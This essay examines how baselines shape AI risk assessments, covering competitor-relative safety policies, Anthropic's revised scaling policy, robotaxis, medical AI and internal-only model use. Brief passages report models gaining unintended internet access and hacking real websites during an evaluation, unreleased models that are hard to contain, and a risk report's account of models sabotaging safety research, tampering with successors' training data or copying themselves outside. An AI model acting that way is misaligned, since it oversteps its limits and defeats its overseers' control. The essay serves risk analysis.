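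A second study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

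Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He argues that faster researchers need more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the effective amount of labor, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress becomes 4 times as fast.

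Whether AI caused that second increase depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the extra computing power without it. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the whole fourfold increase. If it would have bought it anyway, AI caused only part of the increase. Anthropic's policy lists computing power as a separate factor, which supports Tadepalli's way of counting. But the policy requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a share somewhat below half might still be enough.

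### When few people will work without AI

AI-free comparison groups are also becoming harder to recruit. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment on software developers that began in August 2025. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR concluded that its results did not reliably measure how much AI speeds up programming, and that the refusals probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered.

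Refusals to work without AI can lower the estimate of how much time it saves. Suppose AI saves 50 developers 40% of their time and another 50 developers 10%, for an average of 25%. If 40 of the first group refuse to work without it, the remaining 60 save an average of 15%. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the developers who refuse never enter the experiment.

Those who do join may still use AI. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted using it occasionally. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but a larger share would lower the measured uplift. If a fifth of a comparison group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 10 points would appear as 8.

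Long-term reliance on AI could bias trials in the opposite direction, and researchers can't assume that these errors cancel out. Someone who has always used a chatbot may be worse at searching for information than a similar person was in 2023. Taking the chatbot away would then make the comparison group unusually weak and exaggerate the uplift over a pre-AI world.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the baseline without recruiting anyone, using past records and expert judgment instead. This works best for common crimes such as fraud, which left plenty of records before 2023. For attacks that have almost never happened, the estimate depends mostly on expert judgment.

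Researchers could also reuse old comparison groups, as medical researchers sometimes do with historical controls when they can't recruit new ones. The 76 people in the internet-only group provided a baseline for five laboratory tasks, and another team could give the same tasks to novices with a 2026 model. The new trial would have to match the old one closely in participants, equipment and time allowed, since even one extra day may have affected the results of Anthropic's trials. It would be worth recording more such groups soon, while researchers can still find people willing to spend eight weeks without AI.

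## Measuring risk against competitors' models

A company that uses a post-AI baseline has to decide whether to count its competitors' models. If it does, a rival's carelessness can make the company's own model look safer. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and only one company blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. Anyone it refuses can switch to the other company's model, so its safeguards seem to prevent almost nothing. The safeguards still cost money and annoy customers whose harmless requests they block, so the company might conclude that it should relax them.

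Williams and colleagues surveyed company policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. They find this argument intuitively reasonable but unusual, and point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### What company policies allowed in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety policies for advanced AI, and at least six of the policies referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarizes the wording at that time.

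| Company | Wording in October 2025 | What a rival's model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones | Safeguards |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards after rigorously confirming that a rival's model lacked comparable ones | Safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | Protection against theft |
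| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model counts as dangerous |
| Microsoft | Considered capability beyond available tools, including open-weight models | Whether a model counts as dangerous |
| Amazon | Considered uplift beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Possibly the same, if "tools" includes AI models |

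Outsiders would notice a company relaxing its safeguards more easily than one deciding that its model was never dangerous, because the second company would have no relaxation to announce. OpenAI promised to announce any relaxation publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, and share information supporting that claim.

If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical under Meta's test, because a catastrophe could still happen with only one of them. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

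Small changes in wording can affect which models qualify as a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Google's policy, which allowed comparison with widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". By September 2025, Google DeepMind was comparing its model with public models that had weaker security. The later wording no longer excluded a rival's model that had already contributed to a disaster.

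According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how much security they need. This makes sense for preventing theft, since nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally good one. It is less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to weaken safety measures, such as those that stop a model from answering dangerous requests.

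### Whether attackers would really switch

Before relaxing its safeguards, a company would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully increase total risk. All of this is difficult. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't yet tell whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, and it would have known even less about a competitor's model.

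Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret. Even the company that runs them can misjudge them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its classifiers that lasted eleven months. If a company can overlook a gap in its own safeguards for that long, its estimate of a rival's safeguards deserves little confidence. Commercial pressure would probably bias that estimate toward concluding that the rival is careless, since that conclusion saves the company money.

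Suppose the company gets all of this right. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must still hold for misuse risk to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the rival's unguarded model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the skill or hardware to run an open model. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 60 of them can find and use the unguarded model. If the famous chatbot drops its safeguards, up to 40 more people get help, even though the most dangerous model is no more capable than before.

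The third condition fails when the models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model gives an attacker a 90% chance of completing the first step and a 20% chance of completing the second, while the other model does the reverse. With either model alone, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), but using each model for the step it does best raises that to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they show how a second unguarded model can add a lot of risk even if it is no better overall than the first.

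The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest when the competitor's model is well known, free, easy to use and better at every relevant task, and weaker when a company has only found a model that answers the same dangerous questions.

### Accidents grow with the number of users

The argument fails for accidents even if the company knows everything about its rival. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or worsens a mental health crisis harms its own users. They weren't looking for a more dangerous product, and the existence of a rival's equally harmful chatbot doesn't protect them.

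Suppose a careless company has 50 million users and seriously harms 2 per million each year, while a careful company has 100 million users and harms 0.5 per million. Together they harm 150 people a year. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival's, it harms 200 people a year instead of 50, and the total doubles to 300. Its users are now as safe as the rival's, so the company could describe its product as no worse than others on the market.

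The company might object that strict safeguards drive people to the careless rival. In this example, that would reduce the benefit of the safeguards but not reverse it. If 60 million users left, the total would be 240, still below 300, and it would reach 300 only if everybody left.

Risks from AI systems that escape human control also tend to add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and note that releasing a second such model could double the probability. They warn that several escaped systems might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined risk more than double.

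### Why each developer's share can look small

Marginal risk can mislead even when every company calculates it correctly. Suppose each AI developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to cause a global disaster, and each such system has a 90% chance of causing one. Suppose also that only the first system matters, because it either causes the disaster or prevents later systems from doing so.

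chance of disaster = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ), where *n* is the number of developers

| Developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the chance of disaster is 89.3%, yet the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. Since the three are identical, each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only that much. Their marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, so the companies' calculations leave out the other 80 or so, even though the entire risk would disappear if all three stopped.

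This gap appears because the risks overlap. If each developer had only a 1% chance of building the system, three developers would create a total risk of about 2.97%, and the third would add about 0.98 points, close to a third of the total. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide to a company's share of a small risk, but a poor one as the total approaches certainty, when the decision matters most.

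The example also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. If the third developer's arrival made everyone rush, and the chance that a system causes disaster rose from 90% to 95%, the total would reach 94.2%. The third developer would then have added 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.9.

A careful developer could have the opposite effect. Suppose the third company's system had only a 50% chance of causing disaster, and each of the three companies was equally likely to finish first. The total risk would fall to about 76%, 10 points lower than if the third company had stayed out. But its entry would reduce the total only if its own system's chance of causing disaster were below about 81%. At 85%, its system would be safer than either rival's, but its entry would still raise the total because it makes it more likely that somebody builds the system.

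### Twenty small increases

Risk can also build up over time. Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow, from a gradual decline that nobody notices. The compounding that affected the refund agents and medical devices happens faster here because several companies can raise the baseline in turn.

Suppose a company may release any model that is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After twenty releases at the limit, the risk has multiplied by about 2.7:

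1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

If six companies each released four models a year, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would grow to about 2.7% in ten months. The rule is also easy to get around. A company whose next model is 10% riskier could release an intermediate version first, so that each release stays within the permitted increase.

A promise to stay safer than the rival, like the one in OpenAI's policy, should prevent this. If every company kept its promise, none would release a model riskier than the current worst. But keeping the promise depends on estimating rivals' safeguards, which is hard. A company that aims to be 5% safer than its rival can end up 5% riskier if it overestimates the rival's risk, and the next company may then compare itself with that riskier model.

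As with medical devices, a limit tied to the first model would stop the growth in risk. However, the Frontier Model Forum explains that such a limit could hold back the companies that obey it while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to allow comparison. If every developer took part, this would prevent standards from declining further, but it would also treat the current level of risk as acceptable.

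### The objection that everyone else is doing it

Some critics reject marginal risk on moral grounds, as an excuse for dangerous behavior. They argue that if a laboratory's poor security gave it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, an equally careless laboratory across town would not make this acceptable. People seldom accept "everyone else is doing it" as a defense for endangering others, and it seems especially weak when the danger extends to everyone.

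Courts sometimes hold a party liable for harm that would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, setting aside the usual "but for" test because it would leave nobody responsible. The three AI developers in the earlier example are in much the same position as the mine operators.

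Measuring risk against what others already do is easier to justify in biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk of one more doing so may be considered fairly low. But strict regulation limits how dangerous these laboratories' work can be, and AI companies that compare themselves with one another have no equivalent limit.

Defenders of leading AI companies reply that few people make the argument this objection attacks. Employees of a safety-minded company generally think their work reduces the danger, as the careful third developer did when it lowered the total to 76%, rather than that their work is acceptable because it adds only a little. This is a better defense but a much stronger claim, and a company can't support it just by showing that its rivals are careless. It has to show that its own systems are safer by enough to outweigh the effect of adding another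 competitor.

The critics answer that the companies' motives matter less than the rules they adopt. A policy that lets each company treat the others' behavior as fixed makes it harder for them to agree to stop. How much this matters depends on what the companies want. If each would rather stop as long as the others do too, which game theorists call a stag hunt, they mainly need a way to reassure one another. If each would rather continue whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, promises won't be enough, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. A company that believed its own system had a 90% chance of causing a disaster would presumably want to stop, so the dispute may be partly about how many companies believe their systems are that dangerous.

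### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

Anthropic's competitor clause expanded over successive versions of its policy. The first version, in 2023, allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. In October 2024, the company widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy around competition.

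The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The earlier policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet.

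Anthropic claims that it would lose influence if it paused, and that the world would be less safe as a result. This differs from the argument that its safeguards are useless while attackers can switch to a rival's model that lacks them. Anthropic's claim could be true even if no attacker ever switched models, but it depends on a forecast of how much good Anthropic would do by staying ahead.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The new policy is firmer here than the old one, which would have let the company lower these protections if a rival had none. But security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing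 a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic also makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay work.

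*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes Anthropic's new policy as a change of baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic had perfect information, but companies usually don't know what their rivals are doing. In that case, the old policy kept the strong safeguards and the new one keeps the weaker ones. A competitor's secrecy can therefore release Anthropic from a promise to delay, even if the competitor does nothing dangerous.

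### Reporting absolute risk as well

To compensate, Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge significant risks from its models even if it thinks they add little to the danger from other companies' models. Readers can then see when the total risk is large even though the marginal risk is small, at least if Anthropic estimates the total honestly.

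Anthropic must meet further requirements if it decides that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

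The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too. This gives more people a chance to object, but Anthropic itself judges whether the total risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. If it rates the risk as low, the stricter procedure does not apply.

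The policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that accounts for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Critics dispute much of what the word "unavoidably" implies. Anthropic may be unable to prevent these risks alone, but governments could regulate rivals' models, and the companies could agree on limits. Each rival could also call the risks from Anthropic's models unavoidable.

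Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to see it more favorably. They still worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies without adding similar reports. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should do more to promote regulation. But in their view, the old promise was never very firm, because the competitor clause made it conditional. If Anthropic had kept both the promise and the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that openly admits what it won't do.

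Williams and Freund's conclusion is reasonable if the reports are candid and somebody acts on them. If a company says publicly that the risk is unacceptably high but continues anyway, its statement could help persuade a government to intervene. But as they point out, the statement would attract less attention than a pause. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

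### The August 2026 assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the second under the new policy, rated none of its four types of catastrophic risk above "low" in absolute terms. The report raised its risk rating for misaligned AI systems from "very low" to "low" and kept automated research at "low". It also raised the rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers.

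In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's discussion of marginal risk as well as absolute risk. But no absolute rating is above "low", so the company shouldn't need a comparison with rivals to defend its current models. The marginal argument will matter more if a later report rates the absolute risk as high.

The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the absolute ratings, which are becoming less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer capture improvements in its models. METR reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Mowshowitz also accepts a rating of "low" for misalignment, but doubts that Anthropic would notice every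 problem. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

The report also revealed that Anthropic was internally using "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than its best released model, and had no plans to release it. Competitors could not have included Model 2 in their baselines, so a rival that compared itself only with Anthropic's public products would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models already were. The comparison would be even less useful for judging the danger from Model 2 itself, because a misaligned model could sabotage research inside the company without being released to customers.

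OpenAI was also holding back that August, slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios. Two leading companies were limiting access to their strongest models at the same time, which is some evidence that restraint by one doesn't always lead the other to rush ahead. It is weaker evidence that either would pause development, since Anthropic was still using Model 2 for its own work.

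## Not deploying as the baseline

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 withheld it only from customers. "No deployment" can describe three situations, and each leads to a different comparison.

- The task goes undone. If a patient can't get an appointment, the AI's mistakes compete with the harm of having no treatment.
- People go on doing the task. The AI's mistakes then compete with theirs.
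- Only the company that built the system uses it. Strangers can't misuse it, but it can still cause harm from inside the company.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

While regulators wait for driverless cars to improve, people go on driving and killing each other. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, asked how many lives would be lost by waiting for perfect cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, tried to answer him in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model compares road deaths over time under three policies, which allow driverless cars once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In outline, it adds up deaths year by year:

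deaths = human miles × human death rate + driverless miles × driverless death rate

Nobody knows how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve, so Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. The 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all of them, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Silicon Republic's *Why waiting for autonomous car perfection could be a deadly mistake* gives a larger figure, 1.1 million lives by 2070, but that seems to compare driverless cars with never having them rather than with introducing them later.

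A simpler model with invented figures shows where such savings come from. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year, and driverless cars drive a fifth of all miles as soon as the law allows them. Human drivers would have caused 8,000 deaths a year on those miles. Driverless cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 800 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer would save 6,000.

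If regulators allow the slightly safer cars now, doing so saves 8,000 lives in ten years, and by then experience on the road has made the cars 75% safer. If regulators wait for that standard, the companies learn more slowly from small test fleets and take 15 years to reach it. The early policy therefore saves another 30,000 lives in years 11 to 15, so nearly four fifths of its advantage comes from faster learning.

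Kalra defended the assumption about learning by comparing the cars to teenagers, who also have to drive to become good drivers. But a company can also learn from simulation and from test cars with a person at the wheel, and the more it learns that way, the less it gains from an early release.

### Backlash and proof

Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. Groves himself warned in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that it might get "put on ice for 20 years". Suppose that happens two years after an early release, and the cars are 75% safer when they return in year 22. By then, the early policy has saved only 1,600 lives, while the patient policy has been saving 6,000 a year since year 15.

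| Years to reach 75% without early release | Lives gained by early release | Lives lost if a backlash follows | Chance of backlash at which the two policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38,000 | 40,400 | 48% |
| 10 | 8,000 | 70,400 | 10% |

If releasing the cars early makes them improve faster, early release is worthwhile even with a nearly 50% chance of a 20-year ban. If they would improve just as fast without it, a 10% chance of a ban is enough to cancel the benefit.

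Events since 2017 suggest that a backlash can stop one company without stopping the others. Cruise shut down its driverless service after its 2023 crash, but Waymo kept expanding, perhaps because its safety record was good. A company whose fleet was only 10% safer than the average driver would have many more fatal crashes to explain.

Regulators following the 10% policy would also need to know when cars had become 10% safer than human drivers. RAND's press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research that proving safety by road testing before deployment would take decades or longer. A small margin is harder to prove. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause 10% fewer deaths per mile, a company would have to drive them a distance over which human drivers would cause about 270 deaths. At the 2022 American death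 rate, that is 20 billion miles, more than 70 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. Injury crashes are much more common, so about 72 million miles would be enough to show a 10% reduction in them, but a regulator relying on that result would have to assume that deaths fall along with injuries.

These problems favor a middle course, in which a company starts with a few hundred cars in one city and expands if their record is good. This produces evidence and experience while limiting the damage from a bad design. Waymo roughly followed this course. It saved fewer lives than it would have in RAND's fastest scenarios, but by the time its fleet was large, its cars had far more than a 10% safety advantage.

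### Which doctors the AI should compete with

The alternative to a robotaxi is fairly clearly a human driver, but the alternative to a medical AI system may be a specialist, a family doctor, a website or nothing.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who debate a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

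*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests by text. A separate language model, which has the full case file, answers. If the file doesn't include a test result, it invents a plausible one. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

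The 21 physicians in the 2025 version got 19.9% of the cases right, but they worked under conditions unlike those of most doctors. They were all generalists and couldn't consult colleagues. They also weren't allowed to use search engines, medical websites or AI, partly because they could have found the answers online. In the 2026 version, physicians without reference materials got 22% right, and those with textbooks and internet search got 36%. Giving the doctors these ordinary tools cut the AI's advantage from 61 percentage points to 47.

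Allowing the doctors to refer patients would probably have cut MAI-DxO's lead further. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer usually sends the patient to an oncologist instead of finishing the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether AI should compete with a single physician or a whole hospital team, but they didn't test a team. If a team got 85% of the hard cases right (an invented figure), MAI-DxO would add little in a large teaching hospital but a great deal in a rural clinic where one doctor works alone.

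Doctors can also use AI, which gives a stricter baseline. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right without Microsoft's panel and 81.9% with the standard version of the panel. The full system was 62 points more accurate than the unaided physicians, and about 3 points more accurate than o3 alone, which any of them could have opened in a browser. Compared with o3 alone, it also cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

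None of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient, so the researchers could not measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious rare disease. At the study's rates, the AI would find about 8 of them and the doctors about 4. But if the AI also suspected a rare disease in 5% of the other 990 patients, and the doctors in 1%, the AI would send about 50 people for unnecessary tests and the doctors about 10. Whether four more diagnoses are worth 40 more false alarms depends on the disease and on how dangerous the tests are.

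*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that tests should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final answer. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, which could compare the system with the care that patients there normally receive.

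### When the alternative may be no visit

An AI system can be worse than a doctor and still help people who wouldn't have seen one. Utah began testing this in October 2026 with a pilot that lets Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

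The right baseline for such a service is a mixture of the people who would have seen a doctor and those who would have gone without:

baseline harm = share who would see a doctor × harm with a doctor + share who would go without × harm without treatment

Suppose the AI harms 10 patients in 1,000 through a wrong or missed diagnosis, a doctor harms 5, and 40 in 1,000 untreated patients develop avoidable scars. The AI then does less harm only if more than one in seven of its patients would otherwise have gone untreated. Utah could estimate this share by asking patients what they would have done without the service, or by checking whether visits to dermatologists fall as the service grows.

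The pilot's early results will also reflect closer physician oversight than its later ones. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. A clean record over the first 100 would show that the AI and a doctor together are fairly safe, though the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%. To learn how the AI does alone, the company needs to record how often the physicians overrule it.

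Trials of therapy chatbots make the no-treatment baseline explicit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, the chatbot group's symptoms had improved significantly more than the waiting-list group's. This is good evidence that the chatbot was better than waiting, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist, or even a self-help book, because no group was given either.

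A waiting list may also be worse than no treatment. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) compared trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who simply received no treatment. Someone who expects help in a month may put off looking for it elsewhere. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list could therefore exaggerate its advantage over ordinary life, in which people talk to friends or find another service.

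Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when someone seemed at risk. A company that sold the same chatbot without that supervision could not rely on the trial for its safety case. If an employer replaced its counselors with the chatbot, the waiting list would no longer be the relevant baseline.

### Cheap automation adds activity

When AI serves people who would otherwise go without, the amount of activity grows, and total harm can grow with it:

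total harm = harm per task × number of tasks

In the refund example, the agent makes 30 errors per million requests and the staff make 50. If instant refunds triple the number of requests to three million a year, the agent makes 90 errors a year, while the staff made 50 on the original one million. Total errors rise once the volume grows by more than two thirds, since the staff's error rate is 50/30 of the agent's.

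Whether this matters depends on where the two million extra requests come from. Suppose they come from customers who used to give up because the process was so slow, and that giving up harmed them at the same rate as in the original example, 80 per million. The old arrangement then harmed 50 people through errors and 160 through neglect, 210 in total, so the agent's 90 errors are a large improvement. If the extra requests instead come from people who ask for refunds only because it takes ten seconds, nobody was harmed when they didn't ask, and the agent has made things worse.

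Robotaxis raise the same question, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home. The best evidence comes from ordinary ride-hailing. Clewlow and Mishra (2017), in *Disruptive Transportation*, surveyed people in large American cities and estimated that 49% to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not have happened without ride-hailing. For *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (Henao and Marshall, 2019), Henao drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver and asked 311 passengers how they would have traveled otherwise. Ride-hailing led to about 83.5% more driving than there would have been without it, including the miles driven between passengers.

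By that estimate, only about 54% of ride-hailing miles replace other driving. If the same is true of robotaxis, a million robotaxi miles replace 540,000 human-driven miles. At the injury crash rates on Waymo's safety hub (0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers), the million robotaxi miles would involve 0.67 injury crashes and prevent about 2. Total injury crashes would still fall, but by less than half as much as a per-mile comparison suggests.

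Waymo's cars would reduce injury crashes overall as long as at least 18% of their miles replaced human driving. The threshold is low because the cars are so much safer per mile than human drivers. For a car that is only 10% safer, the threshold would be 90%, so a small increase in travel could cancel the benefit of RAND's most permissive policy, which would allow such a car.

Robotaxis' lower prices may attract more new trips than ride-hailing did. When a bus passenger switches to a robotaxi, the bus still runs, so the robotaxi trip adds risk without removing any. A city could protect most of the benefit by charging for miles driven without passengers or by running buses often enough to keep their riders.

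### Keeping a model inside the company

For the most advanced AI models, "no deployment" usually means that the developer doesn't sell the model but still uses it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Employees and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

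Internal use would still bring some public benefit. Companies could publish scientific results produced with the model, such as mathematical proofs, which anyone could use without access to the model.

However, Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

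Events support this reply, though it could sound like an excuse for releasing models anyway. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* explains why a model could be a serious danger even when used only inside a company. A model that writes much of a developer's code with little supervision could alter the results of safety research, leave hidden weaknesses in software, tamper with the training data of its successors or copy itself to outside computers. The report rated this risk "very low but not negligible" for the models of the time, which were much weaker than those that worried employees in November.

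Each way of holding back removes different risks.

| Decision | Customers can misuse the model | The model can sabotage its developer | Thieves can steal the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use it only internally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train it but don't run it | No | No | Yes |
| Don't train it | No | No | No |

A company can make a release look safer by comparing it with internal use. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through sabotage or theft if the company only uses it internally, and a 3% chance if the company also releases it. The release adds one percentage point, which is the right figure for deciding whether to release a model that the company will certainly keep using. The right figure is three points for deciding whether to train or use the model at all, or two if the company never intends to release it.

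Internal use also has drawbacks that these figures don't include. Outside researchers can't test a model they have no access to, so its faults may take longer to find. If the model speeds up AI research, the company will build a more dangerous successor sooner. The company will also have abilities that no customer, rival or government can match, which may worry people even if the model does exactly what the company wants. A developer that chooses internal use for safety reasons would need a safety case for it too, with limits on what the model can access and reviewers from outside the company.

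### Who gains and who bears the risk

It matters who suffers a harm, but adding up harms treats them as interchangeable. In the Utah pilot, the patient who gains from a quick prescription also bears the risk of a wrong one, and can decide whether to accept it. A robotaxi's passengers choose to ride in it, but it can also injure pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk. A catastrophe caused by an advanced AI model could kill people who had never used one.

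Anthropic concluded in February that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. This conclusion relies on the company's low estimates of risk. Even if those estimates are right, Anthropic's owners and employees gain financially from going ahead, while everyone bears the risk. That makes the company a poor judge of whether the exchange is fair, whatever its intentions.

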